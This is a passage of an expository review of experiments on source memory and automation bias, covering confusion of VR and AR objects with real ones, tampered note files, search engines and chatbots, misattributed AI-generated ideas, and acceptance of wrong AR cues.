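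Across the two early experiments and two recent ones, Petiot and colleagues put the rate of confusion between VR and reality at 17 to 27 percent. If people guessed evenly between the two when they didn't remember, they remembered the source of roughly half to two-thirds of the objects. Headsets improved enormously between 1995 and 2024, but the experiments also differed in their objects and delays, so a trend in the rates couldn't be attributed to headsets alone.

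*The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality* (Rubo, Messerli and Munsch, 2021) reports a recent experiment with 19 young adults, fewer than planned because the Covid-19 pandemic stopped testing. The researchers made computer models of 30 toy animals by photographing the toys from many angles. Participants sat at a table and saw the animals one at a time, for five seconds each. An animal could appear as the real toy, as its model in an HTC Vive Pro headset, or as its model on an ordinary monitor. Each block used two of these forms, with 15 animals in each. Immediately after the block, participants looked at pictures of all 30 animals and said which of the two forms each had taken.

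| Forms that people had to tell apart | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Monitor and real toy | 10.8% |
| VR headset and real toy | 16.6% |
| VR headset and monitor | 25.6% |

The same people saw the same models, so the difference between the first two rows is better evidence than a comparison between laboratories. Virtual objects were harder to tell from real ones in memory when people had seen them in a headset rather than on a monitor. VR was still more like the monitor than like reality. The headset differed from the monitor in several ways, including depth, free head movement and the feeling of sharing a room with the object, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

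The figure of 16.6 percent is hard to apply to everyday life. Rubo and colleagues told participants what the test would be and asked them to memorise the form of each animal, which people don't do when walking down a street. They also tested them immediately. Both choices should have kept errors low. However, the same 30 animals appeared in all six blocks, so a participant might have correctly remembered a real toy giraffe but from the wrong block, which would have increased errors.

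Participants also rated their confidence, and those who were more confident generally made fewer mistakes. But among high-confidence answers, mistakes were most common for animals seen in VR. Some participants were sure they had seen a real toy when they had seen a model in a headset. Confident mistakes like these would cause the most trouble for people wearing smart glasses, because they would have no reason to check a memory they feel sure of.

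Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Real or Virtual?*, confirmed with 29 people that current VR still produces source confusion, and investigated how people decide whether a remembered object was real or virtual. Participants relied partly on features of the virtual objects they remembered and partly on what they assumed VR could do. For example, someone who assumes that VR graphics are poor will think a finely detailed memory is of something real. The Source Monitoring Framework predicts this kind of inference.

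### A harder test with a webcam

In AR, virtual objects appear among real ones, so the surroundings give the viewer less help in telling them apart. Fernandes, Wang and Simons (2015) tested this in *Remembering the physical as virtual*, using unusually shaped objects that existed both as computer models and as 3D prints. Participants looked at a monitor with a camera behind it, which showed either the printed object or an AR version of it. Later they saw photographs of the objects and said whether each had been printed or virtual.

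They were right about 60 percent of the time, not far above guessing. When they could also manipulate the objects, using a controller that tracks hand movements, they were right 73 percent of the time. By the formula above, they remembered the source of a fifth of the objects in the first case and nearly half in the second.

The high error rate makes sense because real and virtual objects appeared on the same screen, and viewers could not use the unfamiliar shapes to tell them apart. Ordinary AR glasses have clear lenses, so the real world looks sharper and more solid than anything the glasses add. The webcam set-up is closer to headsets such as the Apple Vision Pro, which film the room and show it to the wearer on internal screens.

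It is less clear whether handling objects helps in general. Rubo and colleagues let participants pick up the toys, move the VR models with a controller, or turn the models on the monitor with keys, and found no effect on errors. With 19 people, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Handling may also have mattered more in the webcam experiment because the participants had so few other cues.

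### Why people tend to answer "virtual"

An average error rate combines two mistakes with different consequences. Petiot and colleagues give an example of the more worrying one. A man called Max walks through a city in AR glasses and sees an advertisement in the form of a virtual coffee shop with virtual customers. He knows it isn't real, but later he remembers it as a real shop and mentions it to a friend. In the opposite mistake, Max remembers a real coffee shop as an advertisement. He may miss the chance to go there, but he hasn't mistaken something the glasses generated for something he saw directly.

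In the laboratory, people seem more likely to call real objects virtual than to call virtual objects real. Hoffman's group named this the "it-had-to-be-virtual effect". It appeared in three of the five experiments that Petiot and colleagues reviewed: the Hoffman group's 2001 experiment, that of Bonnail and colleagues, and the webcam experiment. The webcam result is striking because the test photographs all showed the printed version, which one might expect to prompt people to answer "physical".

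Rubo and colleagues didn't find the effect. Their participants remembered 15.8 percent of real toys as VR models and 17.5 percent of VR models as real toys, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size. Perhaps the memories were so fresh that participants didn't need a rule for guessing the source of weak ones.

The proposed explanation is that people believe virtual objects leave weaker memories than real ones. Someone with a dim memory of a blue mug reasons, probably without realizing it, that they would remember a real mug better, so this one must have been virtual. People in the word-pair experiment described earlier may have used a similar rule, taking a lack of remembered effort as a sign of an outside source.

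This explanation concerns how people guess, so it can be added to the formula. Suppose people remember the source of 60 percent of objects and guess on the other 40 percent, answering "virtual" three-quarters of the time. They would call 30 percent of the real objects virtual (0.4 × 0.75) and 10 percent of the virtual objects real (0.4 × 0.25). With even guessing, both figures would be 20 percent. In the first case, the low rate of mistakes like Max's would come from a habit of guessing "virtual" rather than from a good memory for what was virtual.

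### Walking through a corridor in AR glasses

Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *On the Go with AR*, ran an experiment much closer to everyday use of AR glasses. Twenty-four people wore Microsoft's HoloLens 2, a see-through AR headset, and walked eight times through an L-shaped indoor area of about 200 square metres. They had to find glowing gems, half of them real lamps and half virtual, and say whether each had stripes. Without mentioning it, the researchers had also placed six beach-themed objects along the way, three physical (a small ice box, a camping chair and an umbrella) and three virtual (a coconut, a hammock and a grill).

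At the end, participants took a surprise test. They read a list of twelve objects, picked out those that had been there, and said whether each was physical or virtual. They recalled about as many physical objects as virtual ones. They remembered some physical objects as virtual, but nobody remembered a virtual object as physical.

This is the best evidence that current AR glasses don't often lead people to remember virtual objects as real. The participants were moving and busy, and they didn't know they would be asked about a camping chair. They were also so inattentive that a third of them never noticed a virtual Godzilla 1.9 metres tall.

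The experiment offered few chances to observe the mistake, though, because 24 people and three virtual objects give at most 72 answers. Even if everyone had recalled all three objects, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4 percent. If they had recalled only half, the limit would be about 8 percent. Both limits may be too low, because they assume that answers are independent even when they come from the same person.

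Kim and colleagues suggest that novelty contributed to the errors. More than half of the participants had never worn an AR headset, so they may have been preoccupied with the virtual objects. The scene could have had the same effect. A beach umbrella doesn't belong in an indoor corridor, and during an AR experiment the most plausible explanation is that it's virtual. In half of the walks, the headset also covered about two-thirds of the wall surfaces with virtual material and real stools with a virtual skin. Participants therefore had good reason to suspect that solid objects were virtual, much more than they would have on an ordinary street.

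Participants could also tell the two kinds of object apart during the experiment if they looked carefully. Kim and colleagues say that users of current headsets can always see the difference, partly because the displays have poor colour resolution and cannot show black well. The virtual gems looked pixelated from a few metres away. So a participant who took the hammock for virtual had good evidence of its source that they could have remembered.

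### Are memories of virtual objects really weaker?

Evidence from AR headsets suggests that memories of virtual objects are not dimmer than memories of real ones. If they were, guessing "virtual" when a memory is dim would be a sensible rule.

In an earlier AR search experiment, first published in 2022 as *Investigating Search Among Physical and Virtual Objects Under Different Lighting Conditions*, participants sorted a list of objects into absent, real, virtual, or present in both forms. They were right about virtual objects much more often than about objects that were only real. However, the scoring did not distinguish forgetting a real object from remembering it as virtual, so part of the apparent advantage of virtual objects could be the it-had-to-be-virtual effect.

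Kunapuli, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Object Recall in an Object-Rich AR Office Scene*, avoid this problem by analysing only whether people remembered that an object was there. Their 32 participants wore a Magic Leap 2 headset and stood in the doorway of a cluttered office containing 16 physical and 16 virtual objects. They had 45 seconds at a time to find and select objects from a list. After four rounds, they took a surprise test on the objects that had not been on the list, mixed with others that had never been in the room. They then did four more rounds with a new set of objects, knowing they would be tested again.

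Participants recalled virtual objects slightly better than physical ones if the objects were medium-sized or large, but not if they were small. More than half failed to answer correctly about a real floor lamp and a real standing fan. When Kunapuli and colleagues took several influences into account together, whether an object was virtual no longer had a clear effect, and how long it had been in the centre of a person's view mattered far more.

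Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in recall between virtual and real objects, and they have a good explanation for the contrast with earlier work. All the targets in the earlier searches were virtual, so people attended to virtual objects, whereas half of the targets in Kim and colleagues' study were physical. Together, the experiments suggest that people remember virtual objects at least as well as real ones when the task draws attention to the virtual objects. If so, the belief that virtual objects leave weak memories is wrong in those conditions, although people may keep relying on it until experience corrects them.

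### Would better displays change the direction of the errors?

People who rely on flaws in VR to tell virtual memories from real ones will find it harder as those flaws disappear, so the overall error rate should rise. Bonnail and colleagues warn that more realistic VR could leave users open to memory errors and manipulation. The rate of errors like Max's also depends on how people guess. This table uses invented percentages to show the arithmetic.

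| Situation | Source remembered | "Virtual" when guessing | Real object remembered as virtual | Virtual object remembered as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current display | 60% | 75% | 30% | 10% |
| Better display, same habit | 40% | 75% | 45% | 15% |
| Better display, even guessing | 40% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Better display, opposite habit | 40% | 25% | 15% | 45% |

Even if the habit survives, a better display makes people remember more virtual objects as real, because they have to guess more often. If the habit disappears, the rate of these errors triples from its current level. There is reason to think the habit would at least weaken, because the assumption that virtual things look poor or leave weak memories comes from experience with poor displays, and someone who grows up with good ones may never form it.

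People could also develop the opposite habit without any change in the technology. A large share of the objects in these experiments are virtual, but a person walking through a town in AR glasses might see thousands of real things and only a few dozen virtual ones. If they can't remember whether a particular shopfront was real or virtual, guessing "real" will usually be right, but it will be wrong for every virtual object. Laboratory results on the direction of the error may therefore be too reassuring about everyday use.

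None of the experiments reviewed by Petiot and colleagues deliberately varied how different the virtual objects looked from the real ones. They plan to do this online with videos, as part of testing whether visual markers can prevent people from confusing the two. Participants would say whether each object was real or virtual while watching it, and again about ten days later, so the researchers could distinguish people who forgot the source from people who never noticed it. Kim and colleagues couldn't make this distinction because they asked only at the end.

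### Objects and claims

Unlike a virtual coconut, a virtual label reading "Anna" gives the wearer information. He may remember that the label was virtual and still believe, wrongly, that he recognised Anna before he read it. He would still answer every question correctly on a test of which objects were real and which were virtual.

The error rates therefore can't be applied to AI labels, and it isn't obvious whether they would be higher or lower. Floating text looks artificial, so few people would remember it as a physical sign, but the wearer could remember the name without remembering the text. Experiments on memory for AI-written text are more relevant, though their participants read the text on an ordinary screen. In a closer test, AR glasses would show the names of some people in a room, participants would recognise others unaided, and researchers would ask them a week later how they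 knew each name. Some of the names shown would have to be wrong, to test whether people who had forgotten the source were more likely to stand by a mistake.

### When two people see different things

In all of these experiments, each person relied only on their own memory. In real life, people compare what they saw, and a companion who saw something different could reveal that a device had altered the view. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Seeing Eye to Eye*, created this kind of mismatch at Stanford University. They seated 52 pairs of people face to face in mixed reality headsets, which place virtual objects in the wearer's real surroundings, and asked them to memorise nine virtual objects of different shapes and colours. In the first round, both partners saw the same arrangement. In the second, the software swapped the positions of one or two pairs of objects, so each partner saw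 a different arrangement. After each round, the partners discussed what they had seen and agreed on a joint answer.

Pairs with the larger mismatch found the task more demanding, and their body movements were less synchronized. They changed more of their individual answers to reach agreement, felt less confident in the joint answer and were less willing to submit it. But they were no less confident in their own memory or their partner's, and they trusted the headset as much as the pairs with the smaller mismatch did.

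This pattern is odd if people consider the headset a possible cause. Two people who trust their own and each other's memories but can't agree should start to doubt the equipment. Instead, they seem to have doubted their joint answer. However, the comparison is between a small conflict and a larger one, and even a single swap might have made people suspicious. If so, trust could have fallen equally in both groups, and the comparison wouldn't show it.

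The pairs also couldn't settle the matter by going back to look, as two friends can when they disagree about the name on a real door. All nine objects were virtual, so the pairs would have found nothing there if they had taken off their headsets.

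## Memory experiments with notes, search engines and chatbots

People also forget where they got things they read or looked up, and psychologists have tested this with saved files, search engines and chatbots. The results show what people later remember about the source, but they can't show whether AI output comes to feel like perception, because participants mostly worked with text on ordinary screens and none used a perceptual display.

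That much should carry over to glasses and earphones. But the error rates below could well be too low for wearables, because someone who asks a chatbot for a name can later remember typing the question, while someone whose glasses simply show the name has no such memory. The nearest parallel for hearing aids is an experiment in which researchers secretly changed people's own notes.

### A word added to a saved list

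Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, asked students to listen to about 20 unrelated recorded words, one every four seconds, and type each into a text file. The researcher then switched off the screen showing the file, and the student counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file came back, the student used it to write down the words from the recording, and rated from 0 to 100 percent how sure they were that they had heard each one. The researcher left the file unchanged in the first three rounds, but in the fourth added a word at the top or in the middle of the list while the student was counting.

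All 72 students in the first experiment wrote the extra word down. There was no penalty for copying it, and 19 of them gave it a confidence of zero, so the confidence ratings are more informative. Average confidence was 89 percent for the real words in the final list, 79 percent for an inserted word in the middle, and only 46 percent for one at the top. The researchers then asked whether anything had stood out in the final list. In the middle group, 86 percent showed no sign of having noticed the change, compared with 56 percent in the top group. Finally, the researchers told the students that they might have added a word and asked them to pick it out. Guessing would have succeeded about 5 percent of the time.

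The second experiment, with 40 students, added a surprise test without the file. Students saw words one at a time and said whether each had been played over the speakers in the final list. In the third experiment, 120 students judged the words one by one even while they had the file, which removed the habit of copying everything. In the table, a student in the first two experiments accepts the word if their confidence in it reaches 50 percent.

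| Experiment | Position of the added word | Accepted it with the file | Picked it out when told | Accepted it later, without the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 47% | 53% | Not tested |
| 1 | Middle | 86% | 28% | Not tested |
| 2 | Middle | 53% | 28% | 60% |
| 3 | Top | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | Middle | 78% | 18% | 45% |

In the tests without the file, students accepted completely new words only 2.5 to 4 percent of the time, so the file changed what they remembered. They had only read the inserted word, but about half of them later said they had heard it. In the third experiment, 54 percent of the students who had accepted the word while using the file accepted it again afterwards, compared with 26 percent of those who had not.

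Some of the students who accepted the inserted word, however, had probably mistaken a vaguely familiar word for one from the final list. In the same tests, students wrongly placed 35 to 40 percent of the words from the third list, which they had heard a few minutes earlier, on the fourth. The difference between the inserted word and the third-list words was no longer statistically reliable after Risko and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

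These students never noticed that the researcher had supplied the word, so they didn't forget the source. The experiment shows how an unnoticed source can produce a false memory within minutes. Glasses or earphones that record the day and summarize it could have a similar effect. A wearer who reads a summary that wrongly lists Ingrid as attending a meeting may later remember seeing her there.

### When people know the file may be wrong

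The students had good reason to trust a file that had been accurate three times in a row. In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) tested whether people would still trust such a file after learning that it had been altered. They repeated the four rounds with 32 students, and 94 percent accepted the inserted word. The researchers then told the students about the insertion and asked whether they had noticed it, and 19 percent said yes. In a fifth round, 72 percent still accepted another inserted word.

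In a second experiment, 160 people online typed out only the words they believed they had been shown. Between the fourth and fifth rounds, the researchers told half of them about the tampering. In that group, the share who typed the inserted word fell from 78 to 41 percent, while in the other group it fell from 65 to 58 percent. Both groups kept typing about 90 percent of the genuine words the researchers checked. The notice seems to have helped people spot the false word without making them distrust the whole list.

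The remaining 41 percent may have responded reasonably even if they knew the source was bad. If someone knows that one word in a list of 20 is false but not which one, it makes sense to accept every word, because each still has a 95 percent chance of being genuine. Knowing a source's error rate helps with a particular item only if the person has some other way to check it, and here the only other way was their own memory.

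A third experiment tested whether a better memory helps. The researchers warned half of another 160 people that they wouldn't get the file back, then gave it to everyone anyway. Of those warned, 44 percent typed the inserted word, compared with 66 percent of the others. The warned group was also better at identifying the word when asked (75 percent compared with 54 percent). They had probably tried harder to memorise the list, although Pereira and colleagues point out that the unexpected return of the file could have made them suspicious. If effort is the explanation, people who expect their glasses to name everyone at the next party will be worse at catching a wrong name, because they will have put less effort into learning the faces.

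### Taking credit for what a search engine found

Researchers have also studied whether people who use search engines mistake something they looked up for something they knew. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments and found that people who had searched online for explanations rated their own understanding higher. The effect extended to unrelated subjects. In an example from Flanagin and Lew (2023), people who searched for information about the phases of the moon thought they would be better at answering questions about American history. The effect appeared even when the search turned up nothing.

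Eliseev and Marsh later replicated this finding in four experiments, reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (2023). People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching, so the content alone can't account for the difference. In *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access To Search Tools* (2025), Hamilton and Yao also found that people who used Google rated their own thinking and memory more highly than those who didn't.

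Someone can remember every search and still feel clever afterwards, though, so a high opinion of oneself doesn't show a mistake about the source. Adrian Ward came closer to testing for that mistake in eight studies, which Reynolds (2021) describes in *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*. In one, people who had answered general knowledge questions with Google predicted that they would do better on a second test without it than people who had worked alone, but they did no better.

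Ward's last study tested directly whether people remembered the source of their answers. Participants answered 50 questions from memory or by looking things up, either with Google or through a link to the relevant Wikipedia page. After a short break, they saw those questions again with 20 new ones and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge, from the internet, or had never seen it. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, Google users were less accurate about the source than Wikipedia users and more often credited their own memory with an answer they had found online, which is source confusion in the strict sense.

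Speed is a plausible reason for the difference, since reading through an article leaves more to remember than glancing at an answer on a results page. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, also found that easier searches made people more confident in their own knowledge. Ward reduced the effect by having people write down their own answer before searching, which presumably reminded them of what they hadn't known. The effect was clearest with moderately difficult questions. People know whether they can answer a very easy or very hard question, but with the ones in between they can easily believe they knew the answer all along. Similarly, someone wearing AI glasses might believe they had recognized a half-familiar face on their own.

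In 2011, *Science* published a paper, known for its "Google effects on memory", reporting that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. It also reported that hard questions make people think of computers, as measured by how much computer-related words distract them. Camerer and colleagues tried to replicate the work in 2018 and failed, according to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications. A later attempt to repeat the distraction effect was inconclusive, as reported in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*. Both results often come up in this field, but neither contradicts Fisher or Ward, who measured how people judge their own knowledge after a search.

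### Do chatbots have the same effect?

A conversation might make the source easier to remember, because the answer comes from something that resembles another person. Hamilton, Ward and Yao (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Mind or Machine?*. People who found information with a search engine rated their own abilities more highly, but people who used a conversational agent did not. When the agent seemed more human, its users' self-ratings may even have fallen below those of people who had worked alone.

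If this result applies to wearables, people should be less likely to lose track of the source with an earphone that answers in a distinct voice than with glasses that silently show a word. This is a prediction, because nobody in these experiments wore either device. A product team that wanted its assistant to feel effortless would probably also remove the pauses and exchanges that make it feel like someone else.

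The best-known chatbot experiment on self-assessment is better evidence about trust calibration than about source confusion. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people used a chatbot to solve logic problems from a law school admission test. They did better with it but still overestimated their scores, by about 4 points on average, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review that gives the samples as 246 and 452 people. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. The participants were estimating how well they had done with the chatbot's help. They could have remembered exactly which answers came from it and still overestimated their scores because they trusted those answers too much.

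### Whose idea was it?

Zindulka and colleagues asked people directly about the source of their work, a week after they had done it. They gave 184 people eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the sea, and asked for five short ideas on each. Participants worked alone on half of the problems and with a chatbot on the rest. They then wrote one sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again switching between working alone and using the chatbot. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could only delete parts of it, which left little doubt about who had produced what.

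About a week later, participants read their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had expected this memory test. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and the last column gives average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

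| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they correctly identified its source only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They usually claimed the idea as their own. The reverse mistake was less common, but people still credited the AI with 36 percent of the ideas that they had thought of and the AI had written up.

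Zindulka and colleagues conclude that working consistently, either alone or with AI throughout, helps memory, but the design of the test suggests another explanation. Participants saw the sentence again, but not the original idea. If they could tell who had written the sentence and assumed that the idea came from the same place, they would be right only when the two matched. This assumption may therefore account for some of the high accuracy for consistent work. It would be just as easy to make outside the laboratory. A man who remembers greeting Ingrid in his own words may well conclude that he recognised her himself.

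People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they had turned an AI idea into their own sentence, their accuracy fell by 55 percentage points, but their confidence fell by only about five points. In that condition they were, if anything, slightly more confident when they were wrong. When asked at the end how well they had done, they overestimated their accuracy by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences.

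The results for sentences probably also overstate how well people remember sources. In their comments, 58 percent of participants mentioned using writing style, such as tone or American spelling, to decide who had written something. A name shown on a pair of glasses has no writing style, so the results for ideas probably better indicate how well people would remember where it came from.

### How to separate memory from guessing

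Researchers use a multinomial processing tree to estimate how many correct answers about a source are lucky guesses. They draw the steps that could lead to each answer as branches of a tree, then find the branch probabilities that best reproduce the answers people gave.

Take an idea that the chatbot supplied. The person first either recognises it or doesn't. If they recognise it, they either remember the source, with probability *s*, and answer "AI", or they don't and have to guess. Call the chance that they guess "AI" *g*. For an idea of their own, they can answer "AI" only by guessing. Among the ideas they recognise, then:

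"AI" answers to AI ideas = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

"AI" answers to own ideas = (1 − *s*) × *g*

The guessing part is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first leaves *s*. Suppose people answer "AI" for 65 percent of the AI's ideas and 26 percent of their own. Then *s* is 39 percent, the share of ideas whose source they remember. They guess on the other 61 percent, and since 26 is about 43 percent of 61, they guess "AI" about 43 percent of the time. If they guessed "AI" half the time, the tree would reduce to the simple formula used earlier for virtual objects.

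Zindulka and colleagues estimated the values of 39 and 43 percent for ideas. For sentences, people remembered the source 62 percent of the time and otherwise guessed "AI" 60 percent of the time. When guessing, they tended to claim ideas as their own and credit sentences to the AI. The test also included new sentences to measure false recognition, which was common, at an estimated 29 percent.

Their tree model uses a single value of *s* for AI ideas and people's own ideas, so it can't show whether people remember one kind better than the other. The evidence that AI made memory worse comes from comparing the rows of the table above. The researchers also report that the model doesn't capture how much answers vary from one item to another, and they treat its estimates as averages.

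### Do people notice whether a person or an AI wrote something?

People in Zindulka's experiment had produced the material, and someone who only reads a fact has even less reason to remember whether a person or a machine wrote it. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether readers register the difference without being asked to. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements on simplified pages from six websites. Three sites carried AI-written content, as ChatGPT does, and three carried human-written content, as Wikipedia does. In a surprise test, participants saw the same statements along with 42 new ones, and identified each as new or named the website it had come from.

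Wrong answers can show whether people remember that an AI wrote a statement even when they forget which site it came from. Suppose a statement appeared on ChatGPT's site and someone answers "Gemini". They may have remembered that an AI wrote it and guessed among the three AI sites, or remembered nothing and guessed among all six. If people guess evenly among all six, two of the five possible wrong answers are the other AI sites, so 40 percent of their errors will be in the right category. If they remember the category, the share will be higher. The full tree adds branches for people who remember the exact website and people who wrongly think a statement is new.

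The estimates of source memory were very low. Of 100 statements from human-written sites, participants recognised about 79. They remembered the exact website for about four of these, and for another nine or so they remembered only that a person had written the statement. They also recognised about 79 of 100 statements from AI sites, but remembered the exact website for only one and did not remember that AI had written any of the others.

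Participants barely remembered any of the websites, so this doesn't show that people ignore AI in particular. As Metzger and colleagues point out, they may not have been paying attention to sources at all. The apparent advantage for human-written sites is also uncertain. The estimate of zero for AI sites has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to the 12 percent estimated for human ones. But the experiment suggests that telling people about an AI source once, before they start reading, isn't enough to make them remember it. The researchers plan to test whether making the source more conspicuous helps.

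### Is it harmless to forget the source of a correct answer?

Someone could reasonably object that forgetting the source doesn't matter when the AI is right, since a man who greets Ingrid by the correct name loses nothing by forgetting that it came from a label.

An experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared AI search with ordinary search. When the AI was right, people's decisions were about as accurate with either tool. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. The experiment didn't test memory, but it gives some reason to worry about forgetting the source even of correct answers, because people usually have to act before they find out which answers are correct. By the time they discover an error, they may have forgotten where the answer came from.

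Ward's work gives a better reason to reject the objection, because forgetting the source can cause trouble even if every answer is correct. His participants got more questions right with Google, and then overestimated how well they would do without it. If a man's glasses supply the right names and he thinks he remembered them himself, he may leave the glasses at home when he goes to a wedding, or decide that he doesn't need to learn anyone's name.

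Zindulka and colleagues note that journals and courts may ask people to say which parts of a document AI produced, sometimes months after they wrote it. An honest person who misremembers will then make a false statement about the source, even if the text itself is accurate. They could also lose credit for their own work by attributing it to the AI.

A source that seemed reliable may later turn out to have been wrong. Suppose a woman learned 100 names from her glasses last month and another 100 by herself. The manufacturer then announces that a fault made some of the labels wrong, so she wants to check every name she got from the glasses. If she remembers the source of 39 percent of the names, as people did with ideas in Zindulka's experiment, and guesses at random between the two sources for the rest, she will check about 70 of the names from the glasses and 30 that she learned herself. If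 ten of the labels were wrong, she will on average miss three and believe that she learned those names without the glasses.

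## Experiments on following AI cues in augmented reality

Researchers have given people AR cues that are sometimes wrong to test whether they allow for errors when they know the source. Most of the cues were arrows and highlighted targets, and participants almost certainly knew that a machine supplied them. Some experiments also compare cues in the scene with cues on a map or panel to see whether AR makes people more likely to follow the wrong ones.

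### Searching for camouflaged targets

Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens did much of the early work. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), they had 16 military personnel fly a simulated unmanned aircraft and look for targets camouflaged in the terrain. A cue marked some of the targets and was right either 100 or 75 percent of the time. It helped participants find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. This effect is called attentional tunnelling, in which a person attends to one thing for too long and misses something else. Warden notes in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (2024) that the unexpected object in earlier experiments in the series was a nuclear weapon, which mattered more than anything the cue marked.

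When the cue was less reliable, it helped less but also caused less tunnelling, so participants made at least some allowance for its error rate. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), also found that people noticed unexpected targets more often when the cue was only partly reliable, presumably because they kept looking around.

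The researchers also showed the terrain at two levels of realism. Participants relied more on a reliable cue when the terrain looked more realistic. Yeh's dissertation attributes this to visibility rather than to realism making the cue more believable. Realism made the targets harder to see, which gives people more reason to use a cue, but it did not directly change their trust in the display. Half of the participants also steered through the terrain themselves (Yeh and Wickens, 2000, *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*). Yeh attributes the effects of steering to the extra work, not to trust. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on trust, but the same alternative explanation comes up in newer experiments with better displays.

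*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared a helmet-mounted display with a handheld one. When the display was fairly empty, people did better at finding cued targets with the helmet, because they didn't have to keep looking down. The helmet gave no benefit for uncued targets, and when it also showed irrelevant information, the clutter made targets harder to detect. Clutter and tunnelling can look alike in the results, since people miss things in both cases, but removing graphics from the view would fix only the clutter. We can't infer from either problem how often people accept a cue that points to the wrong thing.

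### An arrow, a map and a picture

Amelia Warden and her colleagues at Colorado State University built dozens of similar-looking objects from coloured toy bricks and placed them around a room. A participant wearing a HoloLens 2 headset saw a picture of one object and then had to find it. In some trials, an arrow anchored in the room pointed to the target. In others, a small map of the room with the target highlighted, or a picture of the target, stayed in a fixed position on the headset's display.

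The cues in their first experiment were always right. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, found that people took 10.2 seconds on average to find one of 32 objects without a cue and 4.9 seconds with the arrow. Their errors also fell, from 19 to 7 percent. The researchers later explained the time saved with a simple model of search. If *n* is the number of objects, *T* the time needed to inspect one, and *a* the time needed to confirm the target and respond, then on average

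time without a cue = *a* + *nT* / 2

time with an arrow = *a* + *T*

People without a cue inspect about half the objects before they reach the target, while people with an arrow inspect one. By this model, each inspection took about a third of a second, and confirming and responding took about four and a half seconds. A good arrow removes nearly all the searching but should not change how people confirm the target. Warden and colleagues suspected that some participants had skipped confirming and selected whatever the arrow or map indicated, which would have caused no errors in this experiment because the cues were never wrong.

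Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, therefore introduced errors into the cues. They analysed data from 56 students, who searched among 48 objects for a target they had studied for five seconds. Half of the students always had correct cues. The other half had a wrong cue on two of every 12 trials, and the researchers warned them that the cues might not be perfectly reliable. On those trials, a similar object replaced the target in the room, and the arrow and the map both indicated that object. The correct response was to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present".

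Accuracy with the arrow was 89 percent when the cue was right and 13 percent when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80 and 43 percent. People without any cue were right about 65 percent of the time.

The paper gives two figures for how often people correctly answered "not present" on wrong trials with the picture, 43 percent and 57 percent. The lower figure is almost certainly right. Each of the 28 students had two wrong trials per cue, which makes 56 answers per cue and 168 altogether. Accuracy of 13 percent with the arrow corresponds to seven correct answers, and 43 percent with the picture corresponds to 24. The map did almost exactly as badly as the arrow, so it should add another seven, for a total of 38 out of 168. That is 23 percent, which matches the paper's figure for how often people overrode the cue on wrong trials. If 57 percent had been right with the picture,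 the total would have been 27 percent.

Warden and colleagues conclude that the most effective AR cue also produced the most automation bias. But the map result makes it hard to attribute this bias to AR placement. The map didn't point at anything in the room, and its users had to work out for themselves which object it indicated, yet they accepted the lookalike about as often as people with the arrow did. Both the arrow and the map showed people where to look.

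The picture was also misleading in a different way from the arrow and map. It still showed the object that the student had studied, but that object was no longer in the room. Nothing directed the student to the lookalike, and anyone who came across it could compare it with the picture. Students with the arrow or map had to compare it with a memory that was at least several seconds old. The experiment is good evidence that people make fewer mistakes when they have something to check against, but only the map can show how they treat an equally misleading cue outside the scene.

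Students also took longer to correctly override a wrong arrow than to accept it, averaging 41 seconds rather than 11. Someone who doubts that the arrow is pointing at the target still has to search the rest of the room before concluding that the target isn't there. The researchers had asked for both speed and accuracy but gave no feedback, so a student who saved half a minute by accepting a lookalike never learned of the mistake.

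### When the real target is somewhere else

In the experiments in Warden's later dissertation, the real target was always present, so people who rejected a wrong cue could still find it. One experiment used an AR headset and a virtual landscape containing 18 objects. Warden analysed results from 33 participants, who saw many kinds of cue, including arrows, highlights, a map, and a line leading from the centre of the view to the target. In half of the experiment, one cue in six was wrong.

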